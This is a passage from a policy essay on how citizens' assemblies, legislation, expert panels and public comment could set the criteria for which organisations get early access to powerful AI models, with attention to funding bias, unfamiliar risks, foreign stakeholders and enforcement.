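Whoever pays for an assembly can influence it by choosing the question, the witnesses and the options. In an exercise meant to help OpenAI test its models, the Collective Intelligence Project removed statements it "could not action", such as one saying that humankind shouldn't be dabbling in AI at all. This was reasonable given the exercise's purpose, and the organisers had announced their rules in advance. But an assembly on access should be able to decide that nobody should get a model, even though a developer with a finished product would not want that answer.

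Independent funding would help, as Zhang suggests. Members should also be able to call their own witnesses and add options. Holding two assemblies on the same question, with different organisers, would be a stronger safeguard. If one put software maintainers first and the other put hospitals first, we would know the result depended heavily on who ran the event or who happened to take part.

A citizens' assembly inside a company would be harder to protect from the company's influence. According to Democracy Without Borders, Yale political scientist Hélène Landemore and John Tasioulas have suggested adding an assembly to OpenAI's board or replacing the board's appointed members with one. Its members might have real power, but they would presumably depend on OpenAI's staff for most of what they knew about the company.

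#### Unfamiliar and extreme risks

Very few people have seen what happens when a thousand hospitals lose their computers on the same day, so assembly members may dismiss such an event as science fiction or be so frightened by it that they ignore everything else. The deliberative poll on public services showed that people's views can change when they learn about concrete cases. This is good if the cases are well chosen, but one vivid story could also sway the group.

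Members should therefore hear about at least two possible disasters. In one, a careless partner lets criminals use the model. In another, the developer gives access to so few defenders that none of them finds a flaw before attackers do. Hearing about both would make it harder to assume that either wide or narrow access is safe.

Experts are also unsure how likely these events are. They know much more than the public about how an attack would work, but that knowledge doesn't determine whether they should accept a small chance of catastrophe to prevent many smaller attacks. If nobody can say whether a partner's monthly chance of a leak is 0.1% or 0.4%, the honest approach is to show members both figures and ask whether they would choose the same limit for each.

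#### People abroad

An American citizens' assembly would exclude people in other countries who could be harmed by the misuse of AI. For example, a thief who steals an American company's login can attack a hospital in Spain, whose patients would have no seat in the assembly. Several groups want a global assembly instead. Patel and Wilson think it could bring public voices into a debate dominated by national rivalry (*Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, 2025). The Citizens' Track on AI campaign wants to make community assemblies and global deliberation central to international AI governance.

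In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Tang propose an assembly independent of both companies and governments. Their main concern is how fast AI develops. In their view, companies and countries would slow down if they could trust their rivals to do the same, and evaluators the companies hire can't provide that trust. The argument applies to access too. If an American developer or an American assembly says it treated foreign applicants fairly, a European bank has little reason to believe it.

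If a global assembly of 100 people reflected the world's population, only about four would be American, and the US government would probably not let it decide who gets American models first. More modestly, an American assembly could hear from foreign hospitals and banks and set a point at which they must get access. Foreigners would still depend on the goodwill of people who don't represent them, but an assembly of 120 citizens with no shares in American banks might well treat a Spanish bank more fairly than the present system does.

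#### Advice that binds no one

The EU panel's 150 members made 23 recommendations. The European Commission said these would "inform" its work, but it isn't obliged to do more. A developer could likewise accept an assembly's easy recommendations and ignore the rest.

At a minimum, a developer could promise in advance to adopt each of the assembly's criteria or explain publicly why it had not. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, suggests a way to put more pressure on companies. A council of 100 randomly selected citizens would choose three sets of principles for AI models, and the government would give certain contracts only to companies whose models followed one of them. Companies could refuse to follow any of them, but they would lose a very large customer. The government could also make contracts depend on following an assembly's access criteria.

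This would work better against a reluctant company than a reluctant government, because officials who disliked the criteria could stop enforcing them. They could also use the contracts to punish a company they disliked for other reasons, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that this is a realistic worry. Only a law that courts could enforce would bind both the company and the government.

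### Legislation, expert panels and public comment

Congress could write the criteria itself. Voters can remove its members and its laws bind developers, so it has the authority and power that an assembly lacks. But legislation is slow, and Anthropic changed which capabilities it restricted within three months of launching Fable 5. A company that wanted to be on a list of priority organisations could also lobby legislators much more easily than 120 people whose names it didn't know. Legislation seems better suited to duties that don't need frequent changes, such as publishing criteria, giving reasons for refusals and convening an assembly.

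A panel of experts could meet within the 30-day window, and some of its members would already have security clearances. The public seems to like this idea. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) cites a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts more than the federal government or industry to address safeguards for AI. Adults surveyed by the Future of Life Institute (2025) ranked international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations above AI companies as the bodies that should determine how advanced AI develops. But technical expertise doesn't make someone better qualified to judge whether a small hospital matters more than a large bank. The people who understand these models best may also work for companies that want access to them.

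Public comment is the cheapest option. NIST could publish draft criteria and take comments for a few weeks, including from foreign organizations such as a Spanish bank. *Lost in Translation* (2025) examined how Australia, Colombia and the United States invited comments on AI, and found that none of them made much effort to hear from a diverse range of people and that policymakers weren't responding to public concerns. The longest comments on access criteria would probably come from companies seeking access. Comments would still help find mistakes in a draft, such as a security requirement that no volunteer maintainer could meet.

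An assembly also disbands when it has finished its work. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy has focused too much on random selection and deliberation, and should pay more attention to enduring publics and how they shape collective behaviour. A hospital association or a group of open-source maintainers represents only its own members, but it will still exist when a developer starts making exceptions to the criteria. Such groups could give evidence to an assembly and later bring appeals against developers that ignored the assembly.
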